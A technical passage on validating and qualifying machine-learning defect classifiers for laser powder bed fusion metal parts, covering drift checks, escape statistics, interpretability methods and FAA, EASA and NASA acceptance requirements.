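When the classifier goes into production, the manufacturer should lock the version that passed the demonstration test, including the software libraries it runs on. The record for each part should identify that version by its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. Engineers can also run a saved set of sensor data through the system after every software update to confirm that the output hasn't changed. This tests the software but not the sensors.

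Stevenson (2026), in *AI Control In AM Has A Data Problem*, expects labelled build records to become valuable for training. If engineers discover a kind of flaw that the classifier misses, they can also run a corrected model on the old records to find out which delivered parts to recall.

Reference parts test the whole system, including the sensors. The manufacturer prints the same small part, with seeded flaws, at regular intervals on each printer and at several places on the build plate. The flaws must be thick enough that later layers don't melt them closed. They should also be close to the critical size, because the classifier may still find much larger flaws after its performance has dropped.

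Tracking the classifier's scores gives earlier warning than counting misses. Suppose a reference part has 12 flaws whose scores average two standard deviations above the threshold, so the classifier finds about 98% of them. If an ageing sensor lowers every score by one standard deviation, detection falls to 84%. The expected number of misses rises only from 0.3 to 1.9, and there is a 13% chance of no misses. But the average of the 12 scores falls by about 3.5 times its standard error, which would rarely happen by chance.

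Drift checks compare the incoming data with data from the validation builds and need no known flaws. Pandiyan and colleagues calculated two features of each sound clip: the average frequency, weighted by energy, and how evenly the energy was spread across frequencies. They compared the two powders with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

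D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Both features had shifted clearly in all three melting conditions. But the check gives the same warning for the standard network, which lost 41 percentage points of recall, as for the wavelet model, which lost 3.5. The check shows that conditions have changed, but measuring the effect on detection requires testing the classifier on known flaws.

The test can also be too sensitive. With *n* readings in each set, a gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 · √(2/n). With 10,000 readings in each, a gap of 2 percentage points is enough. Engineers should therefore base the alarm threshold on how much the data vary between good builds, not on statistical significance alone.

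Yang and colleagues note that ordinary process control relies on long runs of identical parts, whereas printers often make a few parts of many designs, with cross-sections that change from layer to layer. Reference parts avoid this problem because their shape is the same in every build. Checking every layer also increases false alarms. With limits at three standard deviations, a build of 3,300 sound layers would trigger about nine. Limits at four standard deviations would trigger about one every five builds but would miss smaller shifts.

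### Why escapes are hard to see

In the earlier factory example, the classifier accepted about 942 of 1,000 parts and one of those was defective, an escape rate of about 0.1%. If its detection rate falls from 90% to 80%, two defective parts escape instead of one. Rejections fall from about 58.5 to 57.5, but chance alone typically moves that number by about seven either way, so nobody would notice the drop. The escaped parts look sound, and a fatigue crack may take years to appear.

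The direct way to measure escapes is to cut up accepted parts. Suppose the factory wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 0.1%, and at least an 80% chance of noticing if it has doubled to 0.2%. The number of defective parts in a sample roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of finding at least *k* is:

P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) · λ^i / i!, summed over i from 0 to k − 1

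Here λ is the sample size times the escape rate. The smallest sample that meets both conditions is about 9,100 accepted parts, with the alarm set at 15 defective parts. On average, the sample would contain about 9 defective parts at the old rate and 18 at the new one. A factory that cut up 50 parts a year would need about 182 years to examine that many.

Smaller samples reveal very little.

| Accepted parts cut up | Chance of finding any defective part at 0.1% | Chance at 0.2% |
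|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 10% |
| 500 | 39% | 63% |
| 1,500 | 78% | 95% |

Even with 1,500 parts, the factory would probably find a defective one at either rate, so finding one doesn't show that the rate has doubled. CT wouldn't destroy the parts, but if it detected only half of the escaped defects, the factory would need a sample about twice as large.

The factory can notice the same loss of detection much sooner with reference parts, because the classifier's miss rate on them doubles from 10% to 20%. With the same error limits, the factory needs to test 78 independent known flaws and raise an alarm at 13 misses.

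Escapes also double if the detection rate stays at 90% but the printer starts to make twice as many defective parts. Reference parts may not show this, but cutting up rejected parts would, because the factory would confirm about 18 defective parts per 1,000 instead of 9.

Cutting up a few accepted parts is still worthwhile, mainly to look for unexpected kinds of flaw. Parts scrapped for other reasons, such as wrong dimensions, cost nothing extra. Engineers can add parts with scores just below the threshold, which are more likely to contain a missed flaw, but they should leave these out of any estimate of the escape rate.

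### Retraining and retesting

The Department of Defense handbook calls for a new demonstration after any change to the process, but not every change needs the same amount of testing. A full study measures the whole detection curve again. A partial study tests fresh flaws around the critical size, for example with the 29-flaw test, and measures false alarms. Regulators have their own rules for changes, but a reasonable starting point is:

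| Change | Least testing that makes sense |
|---|---|
| Software update with identical output on stored data | Replay only |
| Cleaned window, or new sensor of the same model | Calibration and reference parts |
| New powder batch within specification | Reference parts, and a partial study if scores move |
| Another printer of the same model, or a new part shape | Partial study, and a full one if it fails |
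| New alloy, layer thickness, number of lasers or type of sensor | Full study |
| Retrained network | Full study on flaws the developers have never used |

The 316L experiment is a reason not to wave a new powder through, although its two powders differed more than ordinary batches should.

When engineers lower the threshold, everything the classifier flagged before still exceeds it, so detection can't fall unless a clean-up rule removes the larger flagged areas that result. They then mainly need to measure the false-alarm rate again. Raising the threshold can turn hits into misses, so it requires a new detection test.

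Engineers should compare a retrained network with the old version flaw by flaw. Suppose the old version finds 100 of 120 flaws and the new one finds 104. The new version may have found 13 flaws that the old one missed, but missed 9 that the old one found. If those 9 are all flat lack-of-fusion flaws near the surface, the new version is probably worse at protecting against fatigue failure, despite the higher total.

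Retraining on production data can also reinforce a network's mistakes. If the manufacturer labels every accepted part as sound, missed flaws become training examples of good metal. The training data should include only regions that someone has checked by another method, and some of these should be regions the classifier did not flag. A network that kept learning on its own would be worse, because it could change after every build and no version would have a measured detection curve. It is safer to collect data during production, retrain separately, and release a new locked version after testing it.

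### Controllers that change the settings during a build

The fixed settings of a frozen process don't suit every part equally well. *A novel paradigm for feedback control in LPBF* argues that even optimised settings leave the process prone to defects because parts vary in shape and size. An adaptive controller would adjust the laser as conditions change.

*Researchers Develop Predictive Laser Control to Reduce Metal 3D Printing Defects* (Stevenson, 2026) describes a controller from University College Dublin that uses photodiode readings and laser energy data from a build of Ti-6Al-4V spinal cages to predict the melt pool's glow, then adjusts the laser energy to keep the glow near a target. In a simulation on recorded data from one layer, the controller reduced the number of readings outside the limits from 34,007, about a third of a second of data at 100,000 readings per second, to six. The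 test was simulated because the printer doesn't allow outside software to control the laser in real time. Nobody has yet checked whether the controller reduces the number of pores.

Such a controller conflicts with a frozen process. Test bars printed beside the part would receive different corrections, so their strength would be weaker evidence of the part's strength. Stevenson also notes that an automatic adjustment might prevent one defect while introducing another.

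The second is that the controller can interfere with the classifier. Suppose a spatter particle normally makes the glow dip, and the classifier has learned to recognise the dip. A controller that raises the laser power to remove the dip might also melt through the particle. If it doesn't, the flaw remains without the dip the classifier relies on to detect it. A detection curve measured without the controller would then overstate how many flaws the classifier finds.

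A possible compromise is to freeze the controller and the limits on its adjustments, and to qualify the whole range. If the controller may vary power and speed by 5% either way, the energy density can range from about 10% below normal to 11% above. The manufacturer would need material and detection tests at the extremes as well as at the normal settings, which multiplies the cost.

A cheaper option is to have the controller calculate corrections without applying them, and to inspect layers with large corrections more closely. Engineers could also work out the corrections for a part on trial builds and add them to the settings before qualification. The laser settings would then vary within the part in the same way in every build.

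## Justifying a model whose reasoning cannot be read

A frozen classifier with a measured detection curve can still be opaque. Engineers can inspect every number inside a neural network, but no single number stands for "void" or "unmelted powder", and nobody can follow the calculation the way an analyst follows a crack-growth equation. Engineers can measure how often the network finds flaws and reproduce its output exactly, but they can't explain why it gave that output.

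If people cannot read a network's reasoning, they cannot show that it responds to the physical cause of a flaw rather than to something that happens to accompany it. For example, Snow and colleagues suspect that their network distinguished spatter particles that left a void from harmless ones by combining information from several layers and sensors in a way that people cannot easily interpret. That combination may or may not reflect how well the laser melted the metal under the particle.

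Engineers also cannot predict where the network will fail. When the Oak Ridge network labelled a void more than 600 µm across as harmless spatter, the team could see that the label was wrong but could not predict which future voids would be mislabelled the same way. If a review board asks why a particular part passed, the engineer can only reply that nothing in it scored above the threshold.

### Results or reasons

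The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), which writes guidance for inspecting nuclear plants, comes close to accepting measured results as enough to justify a model. In *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), it does not expect a supplier to justify every parameter of a learned model. Once the supplier has frozen the model, a reviewer can treat it like any other inspection software, and the case for it will rest more on experiments than on physical reasoning. The Department of Defense method depends only on which flaws an inspection found.

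The main argument for this position is that the industry already qualifies human inspectors by their results. ENIQ notes that a written procedure cannot capture all the criteria an experienced inspector uses, and that even highly qualified inspectors vary in performance. A frozen network at least gives the same result each time it is given the same data.

The comparison has limits, though, because an inspector who sees something strange can stop and ask a colleague, while a network may give it a confident label. A network's blind spot can also affect more parts. If one inspector in ten habitually misses flat voids near an edge, about a tenth of the parts are at risk, but if a network used on every printer misses them, all the parts are at risk.

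The opposing argument is that a detection curve covers only the kinds of flaw in the test. ENIQ explains that a few flaws near the worst case can be enough in a conventional qualification, because physical reasoning covers the rest. With ultrasound, for example, a tilted crack usually returns a weaker echo than one facing the probe, so an inspection that finds the most tilted crack should also find less tilted cracks of the same size. Nobody can reason this way about an opaque network, because nobody knows which flaws are hardest for it to detect.

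More test flaws help only slowly. If a kind of flaw makes up a share *s* of all flaws, the chance that a random sample of *n* flaws contains none of that kind is:

P(none) = (1 − s)^n

If one kind of flaw makes up 1% of all flaws, a 60-flaw test has a 55% chance of containing no examples of it. A test needs 299 flaws to have a 95% chance of including even one, and one example gives little information about the detection rate. Test makers can add rare kinds deliberately, but only the ones they know about.

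NASA leans towards this second position because it wants proof of a causal link between signal and flaw. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further in 2019, arguing that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. *Interpretable Computer Vision for Defect Detection in X-ray Tomography* (2026), on CT scans of aerospace ceramic composites, cites her argument.

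Eric Lindgren of the US Air Force Research Laboratory takes a position between the two. In *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics*, he requires a probability-of-detection study, but his laboratory also combines machine learning with rules and physical models, and keeps human inspectors to deal with unusual signals. One of its systems passed such a study and went into service in 2004. He supports this caution with an experiment in which he trained a neural network on between 50 and 14,000 synthetic data points. With the smaller sets, some results were far worse than the average even when the data contained no noise. Lindgren compares these outliers to missing a large flaw.

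Test results are the stronger justification when the process is frozen, the test flaws come from that process, and another inspection follows. A causal explanation matters more when the classifier would release parts on its own or when part shapes keep changing. It still cannot replace the probability-of-detection curve. The brightness band that Parikh and colleagues applied to Ti-6Al-4V is completely readable, but a 300 µm spot twice as bright as its surroundings would hardly change the layer's average brightness, so the band could miss it.

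### Heat maps

The most common attempt to make an image network readable is a heat map that shows which parts of the image influenced the result. Grad-CAM, a popular method, works on the network's last set of filtered images, or feature maps. It first measures how much the score *y* for a class, such as "flaw", would change if the values in each feature map A_k changed, and averages this over the map's Z positions:

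w_k = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂A_k

It then adds up the feature maps using these weights and keeps only the positive values:

heat map = max(0, Σ w_k · A_k)

*Enhanced detection of surface deformations in LPBF using deep convolutional neural networks* (2024) used Grad-CAM to highlight the areas that influenced a classifier's detection of deformed surfaces in laser powder bed fusion. Grad-CAM suits this task because a swollen edge is large and visible, so engineers would know that something was wrong if the map highlighted the powder beside the part instead.

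Small flaws are harder to pinpoint. Many image networks reduce a 224-pixel image to a 7 × 7 feature map, so each cell covers 32 pixels. At 100 µm per pixel, a cell is 3.2 mm wide, more than ten times the width of a 300 µm void. The map could show that the network responded to something in that area, but not whether it was the void.

Heat maps can also look convincing without describing the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and, separately, trained networks on random labels. A faithful map should change in both cases, but some methods produced much the same map regardless, rather like an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts that only two of the methods fully passed. In one example, a network trained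 on random labels recognised handwritten digits no better than chance, yet many of the methods still produced a sensible-looking zero.

Grad-CAM was one of the two methods that passed, but Guided Grad-CAM, a variant whose maps look sharper, failed both checks. The checks are open to dispute because, according to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), some methods that failed the original version pass a reformulated one.

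In layer images of printed metal, a spatter mark is often the most conspicuous feature, so a heat map that acts as an edge detector would outline it whatever the network had learned. A manufacturer that offers heat maps as evidence should therefore repeat the random-label check on its own images. If the maps still outline the spatter after the network is trained on random labels, they are not evidence about the classifier.

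Another way to test a map is to hide pixels. *Explainable Temporal Attention-based Defect Detection For Fillet Joints* (2026), a study of arc welding, hid the pixels that Grad-CAM marked as unimportant and measured how far the network's confidence dropped. The analysis then kept only video frames with no drop, so it shows what good maps look like but not how often maps are good. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) found that scores of this kind can vary widely, depend on implementation details and be unreliable for individual maps. It also found that the scores it examined did not all measure the same property.

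### Feature attribution

When a model's inputs are separate quantities, such as temperature and scan speed, engineers can calculate how much each one contributed to a result. The usual method, SHAP, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the change in score that each one causes. Suppose a model gives these scores to one region:

| Inputs available | Flaw score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
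| Melt-pool glow | 0.50 |
| Position on the plate | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.60 |

Glow adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.30. Position adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.20. Together they account for the full rise from 0.10 to 0.60. The reviewer should ask why position accounts for two-fifths of the rise.

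*Integrating Multi-Physics Simulations and Machine Learning to Define the Spatter Mechanism* (2024) applied SHAP to a model that predicts spatter in laser powder bed fusion, with and without position among the inputs. With position included, the SHAP value for distance along the laser's path fell at first and then levelled off. The cause could be physical, since a melt pool takes time to settle after the laser starts, or the pattern could reflect where the data began. SHAP values do not show which explanation is correct. The SHAP ranking of the inputs also agreed with the model's own ranking, but this confirms only that SHAP described the model correctly, and a model that relied on the wrong inputs could pass the same check.

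For images, integrated gradients does a similar job. It fades the image in from a blank one and adds up each pixel's effect on the score along the way. Bugatti and Colosimo (2026), in *Detection of random porosity using high-resolution in-situ monitoring*, used it on a network that predicts lack-of-fusion pores from layer images, and found that spatter and irregularities in the powder bed drove the predictions. These are plausible causes of pores, but a network can respond to spatter and still be wrong about whether there is a pore beneath it.

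### Removing one sensor at a time

A more direct test, called an ablation study, is to remove part of the input and measure how much performance drops. Bugatti and Colosimo compared networks that used only images taken after melting, only those taken after powder spreading, or both. The images taken after melting were highly informative, while those taken after spreading did worse on their own, particularly for small flaws.

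The best network used both and tracked changes from layer to layer. Its recall was 86% to 88%, so it missed 12% to 14% of the porous cases. It reliably detected pores larger than about 110 µm, compared with 661 µm for Oak Ridge. A high-resolution image sensor mounted on the powder blade probably helped. The two sizes are comparable only if both studies defined size the same way and used the same confidence bound.

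*Correlating in situ sensor data to defect locations* also measured how much information each sensor contributed, and tested its classifiers on a separate build. Testing on a separate build is the better design, since a sensor might look useful only because its data identify the build used for training.

If engineers remove a sensor by feeding a trained network blank images, the network may fail only because the data is unlike anything in its training. Retraining the network without the sensor gives a fairer comparison. Even then, removing one sensor at a time can make two sensors both seem unimportant, because each can make up for the loss of the other. For example, a network might find 85 of 100 flaws with both near-infrared images and photodiode maps, 84 without the photodiode, 83 without near-infrared and 30 without either.

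Retraining a network without one of its sensors can test a physical explanation of how it finds flaws. Spatter can show up in optical tomography but not in photodiode signals. If a network found the flaws under such spatter just as well after retraining without optical tomography, engineers would have to ask what else it was using.

### Shortcuts

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but doesn't cause it. For example, a network might learn to tell cats from dogs by the colour of the background. Shortcuts are dangerous in inspection because an ordinary test set often contains the same correlation, so the model still scores well.

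*Hidden Clues in WM-811K* (2026) trained a model to name the type of defect on a silicon wafer from the layout of its chips, with no information about which chips had failed. The model's F1 score, averaged over the defect types, was 0.383. The study deliberately used the same layouts in training and test data to measure how well layout predicts defect type. Either some layouts are prone to certain defects, or the dataset contains a shortcut. A stronger correlation would not settle the question, because even a perfect correlation can be spurious (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

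Position on the build plate poses the same problem in printing. Oak Ridge's first four builds shared one layout. Most of the flaws came from coupons just downstream of the spatter blocks, and these included the five coupons used for testing. Oak Ridge's patent application for this family of networks, *Systems and Methods for Powder Bed Additive Manufacturing Anomaly Detection* (2022), lists each pixel's coordinates among the inputs so that the network can account for anomalies that depend on location.

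None of this shows that the network took a shortcut. Position alone could hardly locate individual flaws to within 250 µm. But a network could learn to treat a spatter mark as a flaw in the porous corner and as harmless elsewhere, and would then miss flaws in places that were clean during training. Snow and colleagues do not report testing for this.

Build height can be a shortcut too. *ThermoPore* (2024) predicts the number of pores in each layer from thermal images. Most of the pores were in layers 60 to 100, while the upper half of the sample, printed at normal settings, had few. Suppose 40 lower layers average 20 pores with a standard deviation of 6, and 60 upper layers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. A rule based only on whether a layer is in the lower or upper group would explain 85% of the variation in pore count. A network could do as well by learning to recognise height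 from the way heat builds up in a part.

Heat maps may not reveal such a habit. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) makes the problem plain in its title, and a reviewer who doesn't suspect plate position has little reason to look for it. Three tests are more direct:

- **Train a model on position alone.** Give it the plate coordinates and layer number and nothing else. If it scores nearly as well as the full classifier, the test data cannot show that the sensors matter.
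- **Change the coordinates.** Where position is an input, feed the frozen network the same images with different coordinates. Its labels should barely change.
- **Move the flaws.** Print a new build with the spatter blocks on the other side of the plate, and compare flaws of the same size in the old and new locations. If the classifier finds 54 of 60 in the old location and 36 of 60 in the new one, the gap is almost four times its standard error, far too large to be chance.

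CT classifiers need a different version of the last test. Dense metal causes streaks in a scan, and a faulty detector element causes rings around the axis of rotation. If the porous training samples all came from one scanner, a network could learn that scanner's streaks instead of the pores. Scanning the part again at a different tilt would expose this, because flaws move with the metal, while rings stay with the scanner and streaks change direction. If the classifier marks different places in the metal after the tilt, it is responding to artifacts in the scan.

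### Models built on physical quantities

Engineers can also avoid much of the problem by using a simpler model whose inputs have a physical meaning. In *Monitoring and prediction of porosity in laser powder bed fusion*, Smoqi, Gaikwad and colleagues (2022) did this for a nickel alloy, ATI 718Plus. They calculated physical features of the melt pool from an imaging pyrometer, a camera that measures temperature, and gave them to simple machine-learning models. These models reached an F1 score above 95%, while an opaque network that used the melt-pool images directly scored between 89% and 97%. The readable models therefore performed about as well as the opaque one, though at predicting porosity rather than finding single voids.

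Physical inputs may also transfer better between machines. Liu, Liu and Zhang (2021) developed the model in *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Model for Porosity Analysis* because models built directly on machine settings often fail on a different printer. The wavelet model described earlier, which used the energy in bands of sound, lost far less recall on a new powder than ordinary networks.

But a feature with a physical name can still predict defects for the wrong reason. Melt-pool temperature can rise with build height, so it can carry the same shortcut as ThermoPore's images, and a dirty window lowers a temperature reading unless the instrument compensates for it. Simple models can also be unstable. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, is easy to read, but ENIQ warns that small changes in the data can produce a completely different tree. Averaging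 many trees makes the result steadier but harder to read.

### What a reviewer can ask for

No explanation method can certify an opaque network, so a reviewer should ask for evidence that limits the harm opacity can do. Most of this evidence would fit into the written technical justification that ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) combines with other evidence, such as practical trials. The methodology now lists the machine-learning guidance among its recommended practices.

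| Ask for | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The frozen version, its algorithm and its known ways of failing | Approval of something other than the tested model |
| A count of training flaws by type, size and location | Kinds of flaw the network has barely seen |
| A blind trial on flaws the developers have never seen, including those rare kinds and some below the required size | Overfitting, and a detection rate with no margin |
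| Results from several networks trained on different parts of the data | A good result that depended on a lucky training set |
| Detection curves after retraining without each sensor | Reliance on a signal with no link to the flaw |
| The position-only, changed-coordinates and moved-flaw tests, or repeated CT scans | Shortcuts |
| The false-alarm rate in production, with limits in both directions | Data unlike the training data |

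ENIQ suggests treating rare flaw types as worst cases for a learned model, as well as flaws that are physically hard to detect. It also recommends a single blind trial in place of the usual open and blind trials. The open trial normally tests the procedure and the blind trial tests the operator, but the operator has less to do when a learned model is used, so the distinction matters less.

ENIQ expects a neural network to raise more false alarms on unfamiliar data before anyone notices missed flaws, so it advises watching the false-alarm rate closely. The dirty-window example shows why a drop in that rate also needs investigating.

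To answer a review board's question about a single part, the manufacturer can store the sensor data for each accepted part, the network's version, any areas marked "unknown", and the highest flaw score in each zone beside the threshold. The board can then rerun the decision, see how close the part came to rejection, and look up how often the system misses a flaw of the critical size. An engineer also has to sign for the result. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* leaves responsibility for inspection outcomes with qualified people and organisations, whatever software they use.

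## Obtaining acceptance for aerospace parts

Aerospace manufacturers normally ask a regulator or customer to accept a part and the process that makes it, rather than getting a separate approval for a defect classifier. The classifier is one piece of evidence that each part produced matches the approved design. How much validation it needs depends on how much the application for acceptance relies on it.

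| Authority | Who applies | What the applicant shows |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for US civil aircraft | The company seeking approval of the design, and the factory seeking approval to produce it | The design meets the airworthiness rules, and the factory's quality system can reproduce it |
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for the design, and the factory's competent authority for production | A design organisation and a production organisation, with an agreement between them | The design data meet the certification specifications, and the parts conform to the data |
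| NASA, for spaceflight hardware | The organisation responsible for the hardware, usually a contractor | The process, the part and its inspections meet the standards in the contract |

A company that only sells classifier software does not appear in the table. It has to pass its evidence to the approval holder, who is then responsible for it. This can cause problems if the seller treats its training data as a trade secret, because the approval holder cannot tell the regulator which kinds of flaw are rare in that data.

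### The FAA's guidance on printed engine parts

The FAA's advisory circular *Powder Bed Fusion Additive Manufacturing Process for Aircraft Engine Parts* (AC 33.15-3), signed in June 2023, describes one way to meet the US rule on engine materials, which requires experience or tests to establish that a material is suitable and durable. Applicants may propose another method, but those who choose the FAA's must follow it in all important respects. Engine parts with a limited approved life may need further evidence on fatigue, which the circular doesn't cover.

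The applicant first has to freeze the process. A printer can have more than 100 settings, though the FAA notes that far fewer may affect the metal. The manufacturer varies the settings to find out which ones matter and how far each can change, then fixes them within those limits. Later changes to any of the settings that matter require new qualification on every machine that receives the change. The FAA also wants each printer validated separately, even when several run identical settings.

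The FAA's list of examples includes layer thickness and chamber atmosphere, which also affect what the sensors record. A change that requires the process to be requalified will therefore often invalidate the classifier's detection curve too, so it makes sense to plan the requalification and the new detection test together.

The next task is to establish design values, the strengths that engineers may assume when they calculate whether a part will hold. These have to be statistical. The applicant tests specimens from several builds, powder lots, positions, orientations and thicknesses, including specimens printed at the edges of the permitted settings. If the strengths follow a bell curve, the design value is:

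design value = x̄ − k · s

Here x̄ is the average strength, *s* is the standard deviation and *k* depends on the number of specimens and the certainty required. At least 99% of the metal should exceed the A-basis value, and at least 90% should exceed the B-basis value, both with 95% confidence. The table shows both values for an invented alloy with an average strength of 1,000 MPa and a standard deviation of 20 MPa.

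| Specimens | B-basis value | A-basis value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 953 MPa | 920 MPa |
| 30 | 964 MPa | 939 MPa |
| 100 | 969 MPa | 946 MPa |

The B-basis requirement applies the same percentages as a90/95 to the strength of the metal instead of the reliability of an inspection. The arithmetic is also the same, so an engineer can take the lowest of 29 measured strengths as the B-basis value without assuming a normal distribution, just as 29 hits out of 29 demonstrate 90% detection with 95% confidence.

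These values come from solid, machined specimens, so the FAA expects the applicant to subtract further amounts, which it calls debits, for factors such as thin walls, rough surfaces and exposure to heat.

Strength tests provide little information about rare flaws because the specimens contain so little metal. A test section 6 mm across and 30 mm long holds about 0.85 cubic centimetres, so 350 of them hold about 300. If one part in 500 contains a dangerous flaw and each part has 100 cubic centimetres of metal, the chance that any of the 350 test sections contains such a flaw is about 0.6%. An applicant can therefore have excellent design values and still need a way to find the flawed parts.

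A classifier can also distort the design values if engineers use it to discard suspicious test bars before pulling them. The measured strengths then describe only metal that has passed the classifier, so every production part would have to pass the same version of it at the same threshold. It is safer to test all the bars and use the classifier's output only to help explain the weak ones.

The FAA treats inspection as one of several safeguards that should complement each other. The others include process validation, process monitoring, proof testing and periodic destructive examination. The FAA warns that lack-of-fusion flaws may be only one or two layers thick and that conventional methods may have to be combined in new ways to find them.

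Process monitoring appears in that list without any criteria for qualifying it, and the circular does not discuss machine learning. An applicant who wants a classifier to count as an inspection would therefore do well to follow the FAA's steps for choosing any inspection technique:

1. Identify the kinds of flaw that the process produces.
2. State the largest size that the design can allow, which may differ between zones of the part.
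3. Decide where in the production sequence the inspection belongs.
4. Test the technique on components with real or representative flaws, printed with settings as close as possible to production.
5. Set the acceptance criteria and verify them.

The FAA advises against finalizing the capability of a CT inspection too early, because later changes to the part's shape may alter that capability. The same applies to a classifier tested on a prototype.

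The third step can be difficult for a supplier that sells to both aviation and space customers. The FAA says inspecting for porosity before hot isostatic pressing may not be appropriate, since the inspection could reject parts for flaws that pressing would heal. NASA, as described earlier, bases its crack-growth analysis on the flaw size before pressing. A classifier with reference data from only one stage, before or after pressing, will not satisfy both customers.

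After approval, the FAA expects the manufacturer to keep cutting up sample parts on a schedule that eventually covers every position on the build plate. Engineers can also use these parts to check the classifier at little extra cost. The FAA also recommends recording each part's powder lot, machine, build and position. Engineers would need these records to trace affected parts if the classifier turns out to have missed a defect.

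### EASA's policy covers the less critical parts

EASA's *Additive Manufacturing* (2025), published on 3 September 2025, is the fourth and current issue of certification memorandum CM-S-008. Its policy covers only early contact between applicants and EASA, and parts whose failure has little or no effect on safety (classes C and D of the ASTM scheme described earlier).

Classes A and B have no equivalent policy yet. Applicants still have to meet the ordinary certification specifications for these parts and agree with EASA on how to show compliance. EASA expects that gathering enough knowledge and data to certify them will be particularly challenging in the near future. It wants applicants to move step by step from less critical to more critical parts.

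Before the first meeting, the applicant should be able to explain what happens if the part fails, including any new kinds of damage that printing could introduce. EASA wants this analysis to run both from an aircraft-level failure down to the part and from a flaw in the part up to the aircraft. The applicant should also know which process variables matter and have test data that cover their effects.

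In a memorandum, EASA advises production organisations to tell their competent authority before they introduce printing, which typically counts as a significant change to their approval. The memorandum does not cover replacing an approved inspection with a classifier, but a factory that does so should expect similar questions and raise the matter early.

A draft table in EASA's *Supplemental Document to Certification Memorandum Additive Manufacturing* (2025) illustrates what the more critical classes may involve on large aeroplanes. EASA includes the table for discussion and says it isn't policy.

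| Class and effect of failure | Material control, design values and static strength | Fatigue and damage tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| A, catastrophic | Full demonstration | Full demonstration |
| A, hazardous | Full demonstration | To be determined |
| B, major | Full demonstration | To be determined |
| C, minor | Simplified demonstration | To be determined |
| D, no safety effect | None or negligible, once the applicant has proved the class | None or negligible, once the applicant has proved the class |

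The missing entries are in the column where a classifier would matter most, because fatigue and damage tolerance make the size of a missed flaw important. An applicant with a class B part can't yet tell from EASA's documents how good the detection curve needs to be.

It is sensible to gain experience with a classifier on less critical parts first, but years of trouble-free service on class C brackets would be weak evidence for using it on class A parts. The brackets are lightly loaded, so they could contain many missed flaws and never crack. Only cutting or scanning them would show how many flaws the classifier had missed.

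EASA also says that protection against failure does not make a poor process acceptable. It compares printing with adhesive bonding, where inspectors cannot easily detect a weak bond. Designers add backup features that carry the load if a bond fails, but the manufacturer still has to control the bonding as if the backup didn't exist.

The FAA and EASA do not fully agree about how much caution metal printing needs. In EASA's *Comment Response Document (CRD) to CM-S-008 Issue 4* (2025), the FAA asked EASA to tell applicants that metal printing is novel and that, for now, they cannot classify a design change that uses it as minor. EASA kept the minor classification available to avoid an unnecessary burden for parts such as coat hangers, but it wants applicants to inform it even about class D parts. It also expects later revisions to address the higher classes.

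### Titanium parts that have gained approval

The supplement also describes early printed parts that were certified or close to certification, including three Ti-6Al-4V parts made by laser powder bed fusion.

| Part | Some of the evidence | What limits the harm if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hinges and curved arms for an engine access panel (GKN) | 300 specimens from ten batches, and ten part tests to failure | More than one point must fail before the door detaches |
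| Link holding an anti-ice ring in an engine inlet (Lufthansa Technik) | More than 350 specimens from ten builds, nine parts cut up and three pulled apart | At most four of the nine links may be printed |
| Sensor bracket on the Airbus A350 nose landing gear (Liebherr) | Visual, penetrant, dimensional and X-ray inspection, with periodic destructive tests | The other two brackets are conventionally machined |

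Each process approval covers a single printer, identified by its serial number, so every printer in a fleet would still need its own approval even if a classifier had been validated across the fleet.

None of the three descriptions mentions a learned classifier. Liebherr lists "process condition monitoring" among its controls, but the company inspects the finished bracket by conventional methods. Lufthansa Technik also checks the first links in service with a borescope, a thin camera that reaches into closed spaces, because vibration damage there would otherwise stay hidden.

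The Air Force system mentioned earlier is a closer precedent for using machine learning in aerospace inspection, but it does not show that the same approach would be acceptable for printed parts.

### NASA's rule on in-process monitoring

NASA has the most explicit rule on in-process monitoring. *Additive Manufacturing Requirements for Spaceflight Systems* (NASA-STD-6030, 2021) sets minimum requirements for crewed spaceflight, which other missions can adapt. Before using monitoring as a quantitative measure of part quality for acceptance, a contractor must qualify the monitoring system to NASA's satisfaction in the same way as other nondestructive inspection. The requirement covers passive systems, which record the process without changing it.

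NASA wants three things from such a system. The table applies them to an imaginary classifier that looks for spatter.

| What NASA asks for | What the applicant could provide |
|---|---|
| A thorough understanding of the physical basis for the measurement | An explanation, with tests, of why a spatter particle looks bright to a near-infrared camera |
| A proven causal correlation between the measurement and a defined defective process state | Builds with and without added spatter and otherwise identical, showing that the signal and the poor melting appear together and disappear together |
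| A proven level of reliability in detecting that state | A detection curve measured on separate builds |

Because the second item includes the word "causal", accuracy on ordinary production data would not be enough to satisfy it. The classifier could be relying on a shortcut such as position on the plate. The moved-flaw test described earlier would be better evidence.

The standard also refers to a defective process state, not a flaw in the finished metal. Later layers can heal a flaw, as they did in the HR-1 experiment, so to get a part accepted, an applicant also has to show which flaws the defective state leaves in the part and how large they are.

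A qualified monitoring system can support NASA's "integrated structural integrity rationale", the written argument for why a particular part is safe. For example, a contractor might rely on CT for the thin sections of a part and add monitoring data to a proof test where the metal is too thick to scan well. NASA does not accept even a qualified system as a complete replacement for inspection "at this time". It encourages contractors to use unqualified monitoring for the less demanding tasks of controlling the process and directing inspectors.

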